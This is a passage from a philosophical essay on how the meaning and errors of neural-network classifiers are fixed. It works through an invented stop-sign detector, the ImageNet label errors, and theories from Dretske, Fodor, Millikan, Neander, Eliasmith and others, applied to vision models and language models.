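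A missing label is even harder to describe as anyone's intention. In driving datasets, annotators draw a box around each object of interest, and training usually treats everything outside the boxes as background. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the network learns as if she had judged that nobody was there. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations in KITTI, a well-known driving dataset, are missing or inaccurate, and warns that careless correction can introduce more errors than it removes. For *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), researchers using part of a dataset with 300 classes of traffic sign also had to add boxes for signs that the original annotators had missed.

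### The labels of ImageNet

ImageNet-1k, a dataset from 2012, shows how much definitions, labels and aims can differ. It has 1,000 categories, more than a million training photographs and a validation set of 50,000, which researchers use to test and compare classifiers. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and defines each group.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how ImageNet's photographs got their labels. Automated tools collected images from the web and gave each a preliminary label based on information at the source, such as a description. Crowd workers then saw the WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, and had to say whether the picture contained such an object. They were not offered other labels, so a worker who clicked "yes" agreed only that the object was in the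 picture, not that the label was the best name for what the picture showed.

The photographs in some categories don't match the category's intended meaning. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the photographs in that category show sunglasses, which also have a separate category. In the validation set, every photograph labelled "canoe" shows a kayak. Kisel and colleagues tested these photographs with OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written names. It classified 48% of them correctly when the category was named "canoe", and 100% when they renamed it "kayak". An animal expert found that only 1 of the 50 validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species. Most of the others show domestic ferrets.

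Suppose a classifier that learned from this dataset outputs "sunglass" for a pair of sunglasses. The output is wrong by the written definition but right by the annotators' practice. The designers adopted the definition, but they also wanted labels that fit the photographs, and hardly any user of the dataset is looking for burning lenses. The two-bitser's designers, owners and users all wanted it to detect quarters. Without that agreement, the rule doesn't determine whose intention prevails.

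Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, labelled the whole validation set again and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. Their figures allow a breakdown:

| What the new annotation found | Photographs | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several correct labels, none of them the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
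| No object from any of the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |
| Original label wrong, in total | 6,036 | 12.1% |

Of all the photographs, 33.3% show objects from more than one category. The original label for these typically depended on the search query that had retrieved the image, and often did not name the most prominent object. Such labels may therefore reflect the query more than anyone's judgement of the picture.

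The researchers also did not start with a settled standard. They had expected to write the guidelines in advance, but their seven trained annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The researchers had to revise the definitions during the work. The designers of a stop-sign detector may likewise never have thought about a stop sign on an advertising poster, and they need not have had a hidden intention about it. On this rule, the content of the detector's output is undetermined for the poster until somebody decides whether it counts as a stop sign.

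Correcting labels also depends on such decisions. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier attempts to correct the validation set. They found that about 57% of the photographs had been checked in more than one study, but only 33% of the set had identical labels in every study that included them. One reason was that the researchers interpreted the categories differently.

The same classifiers scored differently under the new labels. On the 48,114 photographs with a valid category, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time by the old labels and 77.6% by the new ones, or about 2,450 fewer errors. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since the new method accepts any of several correct labels. EVA-02, a model trained on labelled images, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. On the 2,763 photographs where one new label replaced the old one, GPT-5.4 gave the new label 46% of the time and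 EVA-02 36%. A plausible explanation is that models like EVA-02 learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. If so, the designers' intentions are a poor guide to what such a network will do.

### Why derived content may be enough

Intentions may still fix content. A railway timetable that lists the 9:10 train as leaving at 9:05 is wrong, even though its ink has meaning only because of people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues similarly that the outputs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be true or false because programmers designed the models to produce true sentences relevant to a question. On this view, a chatbot's answer can be false whether or not the chatbot has anything like a mind.

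Derived content also suits product testing, because the tester wants to know whether the product does what its maker said it would. The European Union's AI Act has a similar standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data for high-risk systems must be, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose". The recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu extends this to the labels. The Act's definition of intended purpose, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties it to the provider, the company responsible for the system, and includes the context and conditions of use. This settles whose intention counts under the Act, whereas the philosophical rule left several candidates.

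Suppose a car brakes hard at a red octagonal shop sign and the driver behind runs into it. The company that sold the detector for finding stop signs could hardly defend itself by saying that the output meant "red octagon" and was therefore correct. The relevant standard is the purpose for which the company sold the detector, however its network works.

The detector's job is to indicate stop signs, and on Dretske's definition of a representational system, that is enough for its failures to count as misrepresentation. One might object that a standard of this kind has nothing to do with content, since a brake disc that cracks also fails to do what its makers intended, yet misrepresents nothing. But the disc's job is to slow the car, not to indicate something. The defence therefore works for the detector's output, where people have chosen something for it to indicate.

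### Hidden units

The rule is harder to apply to the network's internal parts. Training, not the engineers, determines what each hidden unit responds to. If nobody intended a unit to indicate redness, then by the rule its activity isn't about redness. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) reports that Hurshman similarly concluded in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network have no functions that derive from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work.

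The 2026 paper proposes a way round this. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A component has one if it contributes to the system's function by doing something in particular, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that lasted in the sea, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming the structures.

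In the stop-sign detector, the hidden unit that responds to red helps the detector find stop signs, so on the new account it has the function of indicating red. If the unit activates for a white octagon at sunset, it misrepresents the octagon as red. An engineer can say this without attributing any intention to the unit.

The account is less helpful with the later unit, which is active when the image contains both red and an octagon. On streets without shop signs, one could equally say that the unit serves the road authority's purpose by indicating red octagons or by indicating stop signs. The authority's intention doesn't decide between these descriptions, since the unit serves it equally well under either. The choice matters when a shop sign appears, because the unit's response is then correct if it indicates red octagons and a mistake if it indicates stop signs.

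A supporter of the original rule can avoid the problem by giving the hidden units no content. She can report that the first unit is active for white octagons at sunset and the later one for red shop signs. An engineer who reads this knows which photographs to add to the training set. The supporter can also use the report to predict the detector's false alarms, and she can attribute them all to the output, whose meaning somebody did choose.

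## Fixing the content by causes and training history

Red things can cause activity in a hidden unit even if nobody designed that unit to respond to red. A theory that bases content on causes can therefore assign content to hidden units as well as outputs, regardless of what anyone intended. In the simplest version, a state means whatever causes it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed that the simple theory, on which a state means whatever causes it, cannot explain error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused her "cat" state, the theory implies that the state means "cat or small fox", which is true of the fox. The same reasoning makes any apparent error a correct response. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

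On the simple theory, the stop-sign detector's firing likewise means "stop sign, shop sign or whatever else makes it fire", so the detector never fires in error.

One repair is to say that a state represents only what causes it in good conditions. In daylight, Joan would have seen that the animal was a fox. But a shop sign photographed at noon from five metres sets off the detector at least as readily as one photographed in fog, and probably more readily, so this repair doesn't exclude shop signs.

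### Dretske's learning period

Before Dretske turned to functions, he proposed that a state's content depends on when its causes occur. A child learns to say "robin" while somebody corrects her, until she says it only when a robin is there. Whatever her internal state correlates with by the end of learning fixes its content, and if a different bird triggers it later, she has made a mistake. The idea suits classifiers because their training usually has a definite end. If a unit's firing correlated with stop signs during training, a later firing at a shop sign is false.

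Fodor objected that fixing content by what the detector's firing correlated with in training ignores what would have happened if the learner had met something else. If a shop sign had appeared in the training photographs, the detector would have fired at it too. Its firing correlated with stop signs alone only because the photographs happened to include no shop signs. A defender can correctly reply that an annotator would have labelled the shop sign "not a stop sign" and training would have changed the network, but that correction would have come from the annotator's understanding of stop signs, not from anything the firing correlated with. The reply also does not explain why the actual training would fix the content as "stop sign" rather than "red octagon".

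Another difficulty is that, on Dretske's definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition has probability 1 given the state and suitable background conditions. Even in the photographs without shop signs, a stop sign was present for only 98.7% of the detector's firings. Dretske could say that background conditions failed in the other cases, but a supporter of "whatever makes it fire" would deny that anything failed.

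Dretske later saw a similar problem in the bacterium whose internal magnets lead it down to water without oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby makes it swim up and die. Its magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. To solve this, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. There is then no fixed list of nearby causes for the creature's state to be about, and only the distant thing stays the same.

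A car might satisfy this requirement if it could learn to find stop signs from painted lines, maps and the behaviour of other cars. The invented detector can't, because it relies only on how signs look and its weights no longer change. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers dispute whether such learning would solve the problem. The requirement also seems to imply that innate perception can't be mistaken, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

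### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution is to compare the causal links. Foxes cause Joan's "cat" state only because cats do. If cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but she could learn to recognise foxes and still respond to cats. The state means "cat" because the fox link depends on the cat link but not the reverse, which Fodor called asymmetric dependence. His account needs only facts about what would happen if a link were broken, not a learning period or a function.

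Suppose the engineers retrain the detector with shop signs labelled "not a stop sign". The detector then stops firing at shop signs but still fires at stop signs. The link to shop signs therefore seems to depend on the link to stop signs, and the content is "stop sign".

If the engineers instead leave the detector alone and road authorities replace every stop sign with a blue square, the detector will ignore the new signs but still fire at red octagonal shop signs. This change breaks the link with stop signs but not the link with red octagons, so on Fodor's account the content is "red octagon". Which link depends on the other therefore varies with how one imagines breaking them. To prefer one way of breaking them, Fodor would need a reason that doesn't already assume what the state means.

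In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog discussion, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts that any theory of this general kind succeeds. She thinks no existing informational or teleological account picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as people assume the content of mental representations is.

### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantics starts from what a state or mechanism is for, and explains this by its history. Hearts are for pumping blood because selection preserved earlier hearts for doing so. A damaged heart that can no longer pump still has this function. Functions of this kind allow for error without depending on anyone's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most supporters don't limit selection to evolution, and that some also count conditioning, other kinds of learning or the spread of cultural practices.

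Millikan's version stresses the consumer, the system that responds to a state, rather than the producer, which generates it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. Each call is true in circumstances where the hearers' response helps them survive.

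Within a single animal, a signal's producer and consumer are both parts of the body. A frog's eyes and brain produce a signal when something small, dark and moving is near. The consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. This mechanism exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them only when the object was food. Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food here". More exactly, its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers exist. The signal need not be very reliable, since the condition only had to hold often enough.

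Paul Pietroski attacked Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, imaginary creatures that could not see colours until a mutation gave some of them a brain state caused by red things. Because they enjoy this state, they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection preserved the mutation only because it kept the kimu away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means that the place is free of snorf. But the kimu would walk in among the snorf if somebody planted a red flag there, and Pietroski thinks the state plainly means "red". Millikan accepts the surprising result and replies that a state can be about something other than its cause. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nutritional value is invisible.

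Karen Neander, another supporter of teleosemantics, holds that a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's visual system reacts to size, darkness and movement, but never to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The signal therefore means roughly "small, dark, moving thing", and the kimu's state means "red". On this theory, a frog makes no error when it snaps at a small dark pellet, but frogs with certain brain injuries do make an error when they try to catch an experimenter's hand.

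Light reaching the frog's eye also causes the signal, so Neander adds a condition to exclude the light as the content. The visual system responds to the object by responding to the light, and not the other way round, so the object is the content.

Nicholas Shea's theory of representation requires a system to produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions, using internal states that carry information about its surroundings or mirror their structure. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by its contribution to the organism's survival, or by learning from feedback. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. A review of Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* points out that intentional design can also supply the standard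 of success in place of stabilisation. For an artefact, Shea can therefore appeal to its training or to its makers.

### What gradient descent selects

A classifier's training history consists of many small corrections. The following figures, again invented, describe a single unit with two inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if a photograph contains a red octagon, x₂ is 1 if it contains the white letters STOP, and each is otherwise 0. The output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the unit fires if y is above 0.5. The target t is 1 for a photograph labelled "stop sign" and 0 for any other. If the loss, which measures the error, is E = ½(t − y)², the rule for changing the weights becomes

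w₁ ← w₁ + η(t − y)x₁

w₂ ← w₂ + η(t − y)x₂

In the training photographs, every stop sign has both features and nothing else has either. Photographs without a stop sign therefore change nothing, because both inputs are 0. With a step size η of 0.25 and starting weights of 0.2 and 0, the stop signs have this effect:

| Stop signs seen so far | w₁ (red octagon) | w₂ (letters) | Output for a stop sign | Remaining error, t − y |
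|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Very many | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each correction adds the same amount to both weights, so they stay 0.2 apart. A red octagonal shop sign without the letters gives an output of 0.6, and the unit fires. If the starting weights are 0 and 0.2 instead, training ends at 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit does not fire for the same sign. The labels are identical in both cases and require only that the weights add up to 1. The starting values, which engineers usually draw at random, determine the difference between them.

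Experiments can show how much each feature contributes to a network's classifications, but "stop sign" and "red octagon" are harder to separate, because being a stop sign affects the network only through visible features. Suppose Ann is told to mark every stop sign in a set of training photographs, Ben is told to mark every red octagon in the same photographs, and they produce identical lists of ones and zeros. If engineers train one network on each list, with the same starting weights and the same order of photographs, the two networks will have identical weights. The training calculations therefore can't show whether training selected for stop signs or for red octagons.

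Fodor raised this problem about the frog, but he had to assume, unrealistically, that the flies in its surroundings are the only small, dark, moving things there. In a training set, two properties can easily overlap this perfectly.

Gradient descent may also not be a form of selection, since natural selection works on rival variants, whereas gradient descent changes a single network by calculating how small changes to its weights would affect the error. Some theories of function require rivals, but Shea's does not, because learning from feedback is enough to stabilise an outcome. The trained detector fires at stop signs because earlier outputs led to corrections, and that is the general kind of history that counts on Shea's theory.

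### Why the two rules disagree

On a Neander-style rule, the content depends on what training could make the detector sensitive to. The detector responds as before to a stop sign that has lost its legal status, but may well respond differently to a legally valid one painted green. Training made it sensitive to how the sign looks, so its firing means "red octagon". By this rule, the 96 firings at shop signs are correct, and the detector made 17 errors in the 1,000 photographs.

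A supporter of "stop sign" could use Neander's own condition about light to argue that the detector responds to red octagons as a means of responding to stop signs, just as the frog responds to light as a means of responding to the object. Neander would probably answer, as she does about food, that the system isn't sensitive to the further property of being a stop sign. But stop signs are a less clear case than frog food. A road authority paints a sign red because it will be a stop sign, whereas being nutritious doesn't make a fly dark. Some critics already doubt that Neander's condition is consistent with the rest of her theory, and the choice between "stop sign" and "red octagon" may depend on how one reads that condition.

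A Millikan-style rule requires someone to identify the consumer, the system that uses the detector's output. Suppose the output controls a car's brakes, and the engineers kept the braking system after trials because it stopped the car where it had to stop. Every successful stop was at a red octagon that was also a stop sign, but only its being a stop sign explains why stopping there was useful. The detector's firing therefore means "stop sign", and the detector made 109 errors. If the consumer were the paint manufacturer's counting program, the same reasoning would give "red octagon".

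However, the rule may also support a content other than "stop sign". Stopping is useful at these signs mainly because other traffic has priority there, so one could argue that the firing means "other traffic has priority here". Critics have made a similar point about the frog. A fly doesn't benefit the frog if the fly is infected or a crow is waiting nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the producer must receive some information about a condition before the condition can be part of the content. The frog's eyes receive no information about infections. But the detector did receive information about priority during training, because stop signs stand where other traffic has priority, so her reply doesn't clearly exclude "other traffic has priority here".

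Nicholas Agar combines the two approaches and takes the frog's signal to mean "small, dark, moving frog food". The matching content for the detector is "red octagonal stop sign". Every stop sign in the 1,000 photographs is a red octagon, so this content also gives 109 errors. Its error count could differ from that of "stop sign" only if the photographs included a faded or green stop sign. Other philosophers accept that the frog's signal has no fully determinate content, and they could say the same about the detector.

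Neander defends her rule partly by pointing to what scientists use content to explain. Theories of vision explain how a brain registers visible features first, and only then anything that matters for survival. Similarly, "red octagon" is more useful to an engineer who wants to know why the detector fires at shop signs. "Stop sign" is more useful for explaining why the braking system worked in its trials and why it fails on a street full of shop signs. Both explanations can be correct, but they may assign content to different things. The Neander-style content, "red octagon", belongs to the detector as a sensor, and the Millikan-style content, "stop sign", belongs to a signal between the detector and the brakes.

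### Whether the labels bring the designer back

Teleosemantics was meant to explain content without appealing to anyone's intentions. Yet people chose the detector's training photographs, labels and measure of error. Had they weighted a missed stop sign ten times as heavily as a false alarm, training would have produced a different detector. If the detector's function depends on those choices, its content may be only derived from those people's intentions.

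If Ann and Ben's two networks differ in content, the difference must come from what the annotators were trying to mark, because nothing else differs. Appealing to training history would then be an indirect way of appealing to people's intentions.

Selective breeding suggests the opposite answer, because breeders' intentions can start a process of selection without determining what it selects for. Breeders of homing pigeons have long chosen birds that return quickly to the loft. Their intentions are part of the history, but it would be odd to conclude that a pigeon's sense of where its loft lies is about the loft only because breeders meant it to be. Breeders can also be wrong about what they are selecting for. If a breeder believes he is breeding for intelligence but keeps whichever birds come home, his birds' abilities have the function of bringing them home.

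Similarly, the engineers wanted a stop sign detector, but training preserved whatever reduced the error, which produced a sensitivity to red octagons. The content "red octagon" differs from what the engineers wanted, so it can't simply be a copy of their intention.

The comparison with pigeon breeding is weaker for "stop sign". Whether a pigeon reaches the loft doesn't depend on what the breeder thinks, but a label is somebody's judgement. Training with labels is more like breeding dogs for a show, where a dog succeeds if a judge considers it elegant. The designers' viewpoint therefore helps fix the content on some versions of the theory but not on others. The Neander-style rule needs people only as causes, because what they meant by the labels makes no difference to what the network became sensitive to. If the labels are supposed to make the content "stop sign", what Ann meant by them is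 essential. The Millikan-style rule can avoid relying on Ann by appealing to successful stops on the road, but the engineers still decided what would count as success.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that the function that fixes an artefact's content may depend on its maker's intentions, but still thinks that machines could share human concepts. On his view, an artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided its production, so a later use that played no part in shaping it doesn't count. In 2021 he compared a medical chatbot with GPT-3, an early large language model that its makers trained to continue texts. The chatbot's function would be to diagnose patients, which requires it to keep track of rashes and swellings. It could therefore represent them, even though it receives only text. GPT-3 had a purely linguistic function, and using it later to answer medical questions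 did not change that.

Butlin then asks how such a chatbot could have the same concept of a rash as its users. He relies on social externalism, the view that the content of a person's concept can depend on how others use the associated word. Somebody who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh still has the concept of arthritis, partly because she would accept correction from a doctor. Butlin argues that a chatbot could share its users' concepts in the same way if it tended to adjust its use of a word when people corrected it. It could also rely on what patients tell it about their headaches, much as people rely on a friend who recognises birds by their song.

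The stop-sign detector fits this account poorly. It prints the words "stop sign", but corrections after training don't change when it prints them. A detector that the engineers regularly retrain on drivers' corrections fits better, if the retraining counts as part of the system. Even then, the engineers would be only a few speakers among many, and could no more decide what "stop sign" means than a patient can decide what "arthritis" means.

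### SmartCredit and its training cases

Cappelen and Dever also take an externalist view. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that a bank uses to assess applicants. The program classifies Lucie as a high risk, so the bank refuses her a mortgage. The output is a reason to refuse her only if it is about risk.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. Kripke held, roughly, that a name refers to a person because somebody once gave it to her and later speakers passed it on, even if they believe false things about her. Cappelen and Dever drop the parts specific to humans, such as the naming ceremony, and keep the causal pattern, in which an early event ties a term to something in the world and later uses inherit the connection. SmartCredit's training cases can tie its output to the world like this. If the training history connects the output with high-risk borrowers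 in the right way, the output is about being a high risk. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the network, just as nobody could tell from the sound of a name whom it refers to.

The training cases share many properties, and the theory must specify which of them the output is anchored to. Kripke's account has the same difficulty, since anyone who points at a tiger and names its kind is also pointing at an animal and at something striped. Suppose SmartCredit learned from 1,000 past borrowers, and the 200 who failed to repay were also the only ones who lived in a certain district. The output could then be anchored to the risk or to the district. If it means "high risk" and Lucie would have repaid, the program was wrong about her. If it means "lives in that district" and she does, the program was right, and the bank was wrong to treat the output as a reason to refuse her a loan.

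We can't settle this from the numbers, but we might be able to from how the bank produced the labels. The bank recorded borrowers as failures because they had not repaid. It would have given a different label to a borrower in the district who repaid, and the same label as the 200 to a borrower elsewhere who defaulted. So failure to repay, rather than the district, explains the labels. This supports "high risk" without relying on what any annotator had in mind, although the bank still chose to record repayment.

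The same test distinguishes Ann from Ben. If a red octagonal shop sign had been among the photographs, Ann would have marked it 0 and Ben 1. Their networks can therefore differ in content under a historical theory on which content depends on the causes of the labels as well as the labels. Here, though, the result of the test does depend on how the annotators understood their task.

Cappelen and Dever's view is in tension with their argument about StopSignDetector, which suggested that the system's causal link with some structural property of photographs outweighs any link with stop signs. By the same reasoning, SmartCredit would respond to some structural property of application files. They can reply that what a system detects may differ from what its output is about, but then the causal history must determine more than what the system detects. In practice, anyone who uses their theory to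 defend reading SmartCredit's output as "high risk" needs records of where the training cases came from and how they were labeled.

### The same weights without a history

Historical theories have the strange consequence that an exact physical replica of a person could lack thoughts. Donald Davidson imagined such a replica of himself, called Swampman, formed by an accidental collision of particles. Swampman talks and behaves so much like Davidson that his friends notice no difference, but he did not evolve or learn, and nobody designed him. On standard versions of teleosemantics, his parts therefore have no functions and his brain states have no content, so when he appears to recognise a friend, he has no thought about her.

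According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan and Neander answer that the common intuition that Swampman has thoughts is false. Water without H₂O is impossible, because water is H₂O, even though somebody in 1700 might have thought it possible. Having thoughts may likewise depend on history, as being somebody's child does. Papineau answers that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman can't refute it. Peter Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce content to functions can't allow content without functions even as a possibility.

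In a machine version, a random number generator fills a file with numbers that happen to match the weights of the stop-sign detector exactly. If the detector has a million weights of 16 bits each, the probability of this is 1 in 2^16,000,000. An ordinary copy of the trained detector differs because its weights derive from the training, so the copy can inherit the functions of the original weights.

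The random detector would behave exactly like the trained one, but on a purely historical theory its firing would mean nothing, so it would make neither 109 errors nor 17. This conclusion is easier to accept than the verdict on Swampman, because much of the resistance to that verdict comes from intuitions about consciousness. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this looks like content. Few people have such an intuition about a stop-sign detector.

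The verdict still has a drawback, which is that it makes the explanation of the car's behavior depend on the detector's history. Suppose the owners of a car install the random detector, find that it works, and keep it for that reason. The detector then starts to build a history of success, and on a theory like Shea's its states can come to have content. On the first day, we can't explain why the car braked by saying "it took the shop sign for a stop sign." A year later we may be able to, although the mechanism and the braking are exactly the same.

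Some philosophers avoid this result by defining functions in ways that depend less on the past. Bence Nanay, for instance, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. The detector has no fitness, and the nearest substitute is its usefulness to its owners, so its function would again depend on users' purposes.

### Training history and success in language models

Training history also matters for systems whose task is hard to describe. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's ideas to models that process only text. These models have internal states whose relations mirror relations in the world, such as those between countries and their capitals. But such correspondences are very common, and one can ground content only if it helps explain the system's success, so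 we need to know what counts as success.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people have heard the news. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, since most people still write "Warsaw".

To choose between these descriptions, Williams looks at what stabilised the model's behaviour. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in existing texts, and the error depends on what came next in the text. A false continuation adds no error if it matches the text. A model with only this training has the task of producing probable text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, and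 a second network learns their preferences and scores the model's output. People may reject an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of giving true or otherwise appropriate answers, because the truth of such answers helped to cause its present behaviour.

A model's training history affects how researchers should score it. Williams discusses a 2023 experiment in which researchers altered internal states that seemed to encode the location of cities, then checked whether the models still named the right country. Because the models had only learned to predict text, Williams thinks the researchers should have measured whether the models still produced the most probable word, even when that word was wrong. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

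Williams's case for truth as the standard after human feedback is weaker than his case for probability before it. People reward answers they believe are true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would make "Sydney" more likely, and the task could be described as giving answers that people approve of. Williams can point out that where people know the facts, the truth of an answer helps explain their approval, just as the fact that something is a stop sign helps explain Ann's label. In both cases, the world affects the correction through a human judgement, and a historical theory has to treat the thing judged, rather than the judgement, as what fixes the content.

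A pre-trained model could still represent the world in order to predict text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might first represent a country's real capital and then give a different one. So the task a whole system is trained on doesn't settle what its internal states represent, just as the stop-sign detector's task doesn't settle what its hidden units respond to.

### The charge that the explanation starts too late

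Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that theories of this kind cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu accepts that natural selection requires no representation. But on Wu's account, teleosemantics applies to a state only if the system already uses that state downstream in the right way, and an explanation of the first representation should also explain this organised use. Wu finds a similar gap in Dretske's learning period, because a system can learn to use an indicator only if it already has a suitable structure of causes and functions.

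The charge is limited, since Wu accepts that teleosemantics may correctly explain which content a state has in a system that already represents things. If so, the charge does not affect the dispute between "stop sign" and "red octagon". In a classifier, the downstream organisation comes from engineers, who connect the layers, write the program that calculates the error and wire the output to the brakes. Explaining its origin this way gives the designers a larger role in the account.

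A supporter of teleosemantics could reply that the organisation need not come first. Before training, a network's later units already receive numbers from the earlier ones, but with random weights they don't usefully distinguish stop signs from trees. Gradient descent changes the earlier and later units together, so the signal and its use develop at the same time. A useful organisation can therefore arise gradually from a merely causal one. Wu would ask whether the later units have become sensitive to what the signal is about or only to statistical patterns in the training data, and the history of corrections is compatible with both.

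Wu also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an outside observer. During training, a wrong output changes the network's weights, but after training the detector can misfire at the same shop sign every day for a year without anything inside it changing as a result.

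## Fixing the content by what is available to the system itself

The detector receives only pixel values, so it cannot register that it keeps misfiring at the same shop sign. Most of the rules so far rely on facts the detector has no access to, such as what the engineers wanted or how the annotators produced the labels. They answer Clancey's question of who owns the representations from an outsider's viewpoint. Chris Eliasmith, Mark Bickhard and Giulio Tononi start instead from what is available to the system itself, though they disagree about what that is.

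### The observer's perspective and the animal's

Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, contrasts two ways of finding out what a brain cell represents. An experimenter who takes the observer's perspective shows an animal known objects and records which cells respond. This gives her p(response | stimulus), the probability of a response given a stimulus. The animal, by contrast, has only the responses of its own cells and must work out what is probably in front of it, which depends on p(stimulus | response). A system's perspective in this sense depends only on which information reaches it, so even a single cell can have one.

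The name "bug detectors" for certain cells in the frog's retina is a well-known product of the observer's perspective. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues found that these cells respond to black, fly-sized dots, and Dretske later accepted that they represent edible bugs. Eliasmith objects that such experiments show what makes the cells fire, whereas the frog's later cells must work in the other direction, from the firing to the bug. He also dislikes the word "detector", because a nerve cell's response varies in degree.

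For the stop-sign detector, the observer's figure is P(fires | stop sign) = 392/400 = 0.98. The figure for red octagons is 488/500 = 0.976, so the two figures hardly help to choose between the contents. The reverse probabilities, which are the shares of firings from the earlier table, differ more. P(stop sign | fires) is 0.80 and P(red octagon | fires) is 0.99, so somebody with only the firing to go on should be much more confident of a red octagon than of a stop sign. But this difference can't settle the content, because every stop sign in the example is a red octagon, and a wider category can never have the lower probability. "Physical object" would have a probability of 1.

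Eliasmith's own proposal avoids this problem. He suggests that a cell's responses are about the set of causes on which they depend most strongly, across all conditions. He measures dependence by mutual information, which is the average amount that one fact reveals about another:

I = Σ p(s, r) · log₂ [ p(s, r) / (p(s) · p(r)) ]

Here s indicates whether the object is present, r indicates whether the detector fires, and the sum covers all four combinations. The result is 0 if s and r are independent, and it is at most 1 bit because the response is yes-or-no. "Physical object" now scores 0, since physical objects are in view whether or not the detector fires.

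| Photographs | Information about stop signs (bits) | Information about red octagons (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No shop signs, as in training | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The original 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| A street with many shop signs | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Wherever there are shop signs, the proposal assigns the content "red octagon." It also allows for error. The response of H1, a cell in the blowfly's visual system, depends most strongly on horizontal velocity. If an experimenter flashes several lights in quick succession, the cell responds as if something had moved. Its response still represents a certain horizontal velocity, so it misrepresents the lights.

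Eliasmith's main evidence for the animal's perspective comes from the same cell. Researchers recorded from H1 in a tethered fly and plotted the results both ways. The best estimate of the velocity, given the number of spikes, was nearly a straight line, while the expected number of spikes, given the velocity, was a much less convenient S-shaped curve. That simplicity is a good reason for a scientist to use the first plot, but it is only weak evidence about what the cell's response means.

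A more serious difficulty is that all these values shift with how common each sign is. By Bayes' rule,

P(stop sign | fires) = P(fires | stop sign) · P(stop sign) / P(fires)

This is why the figure was only 0.20 on the street with many shop signs, where the detector was the same but stop signs were a quarter as common. Likewise, if an experimenter shows a frog only paper dots, the probability of a bug given the firing is zero.

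Eliasmith recommends using the frequencies that occur naturally. A frog has a natural habitat, but it is unclear what the detector's natural habitat would be. The only frequencies that affected its weights are those of the training photographs, where the two contents tie at 0.88 bits. "Red octagon" scores higher only if we add photographs that were not used to train the detector. Whoever chooses the photographs therefore strongly influences the content, as does whoever draws up the list of candidates. If "whatever makes it fire" is on the list, it scores highest, at 1 bit. Eliasmith mentions a similar worry about velocities and nearby flashes, which he takes up in other work. He also concedes that a scientist who adopts the animal's perspective is still an observer, one who limits herself to the animal's information.

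### Error that the system can detect

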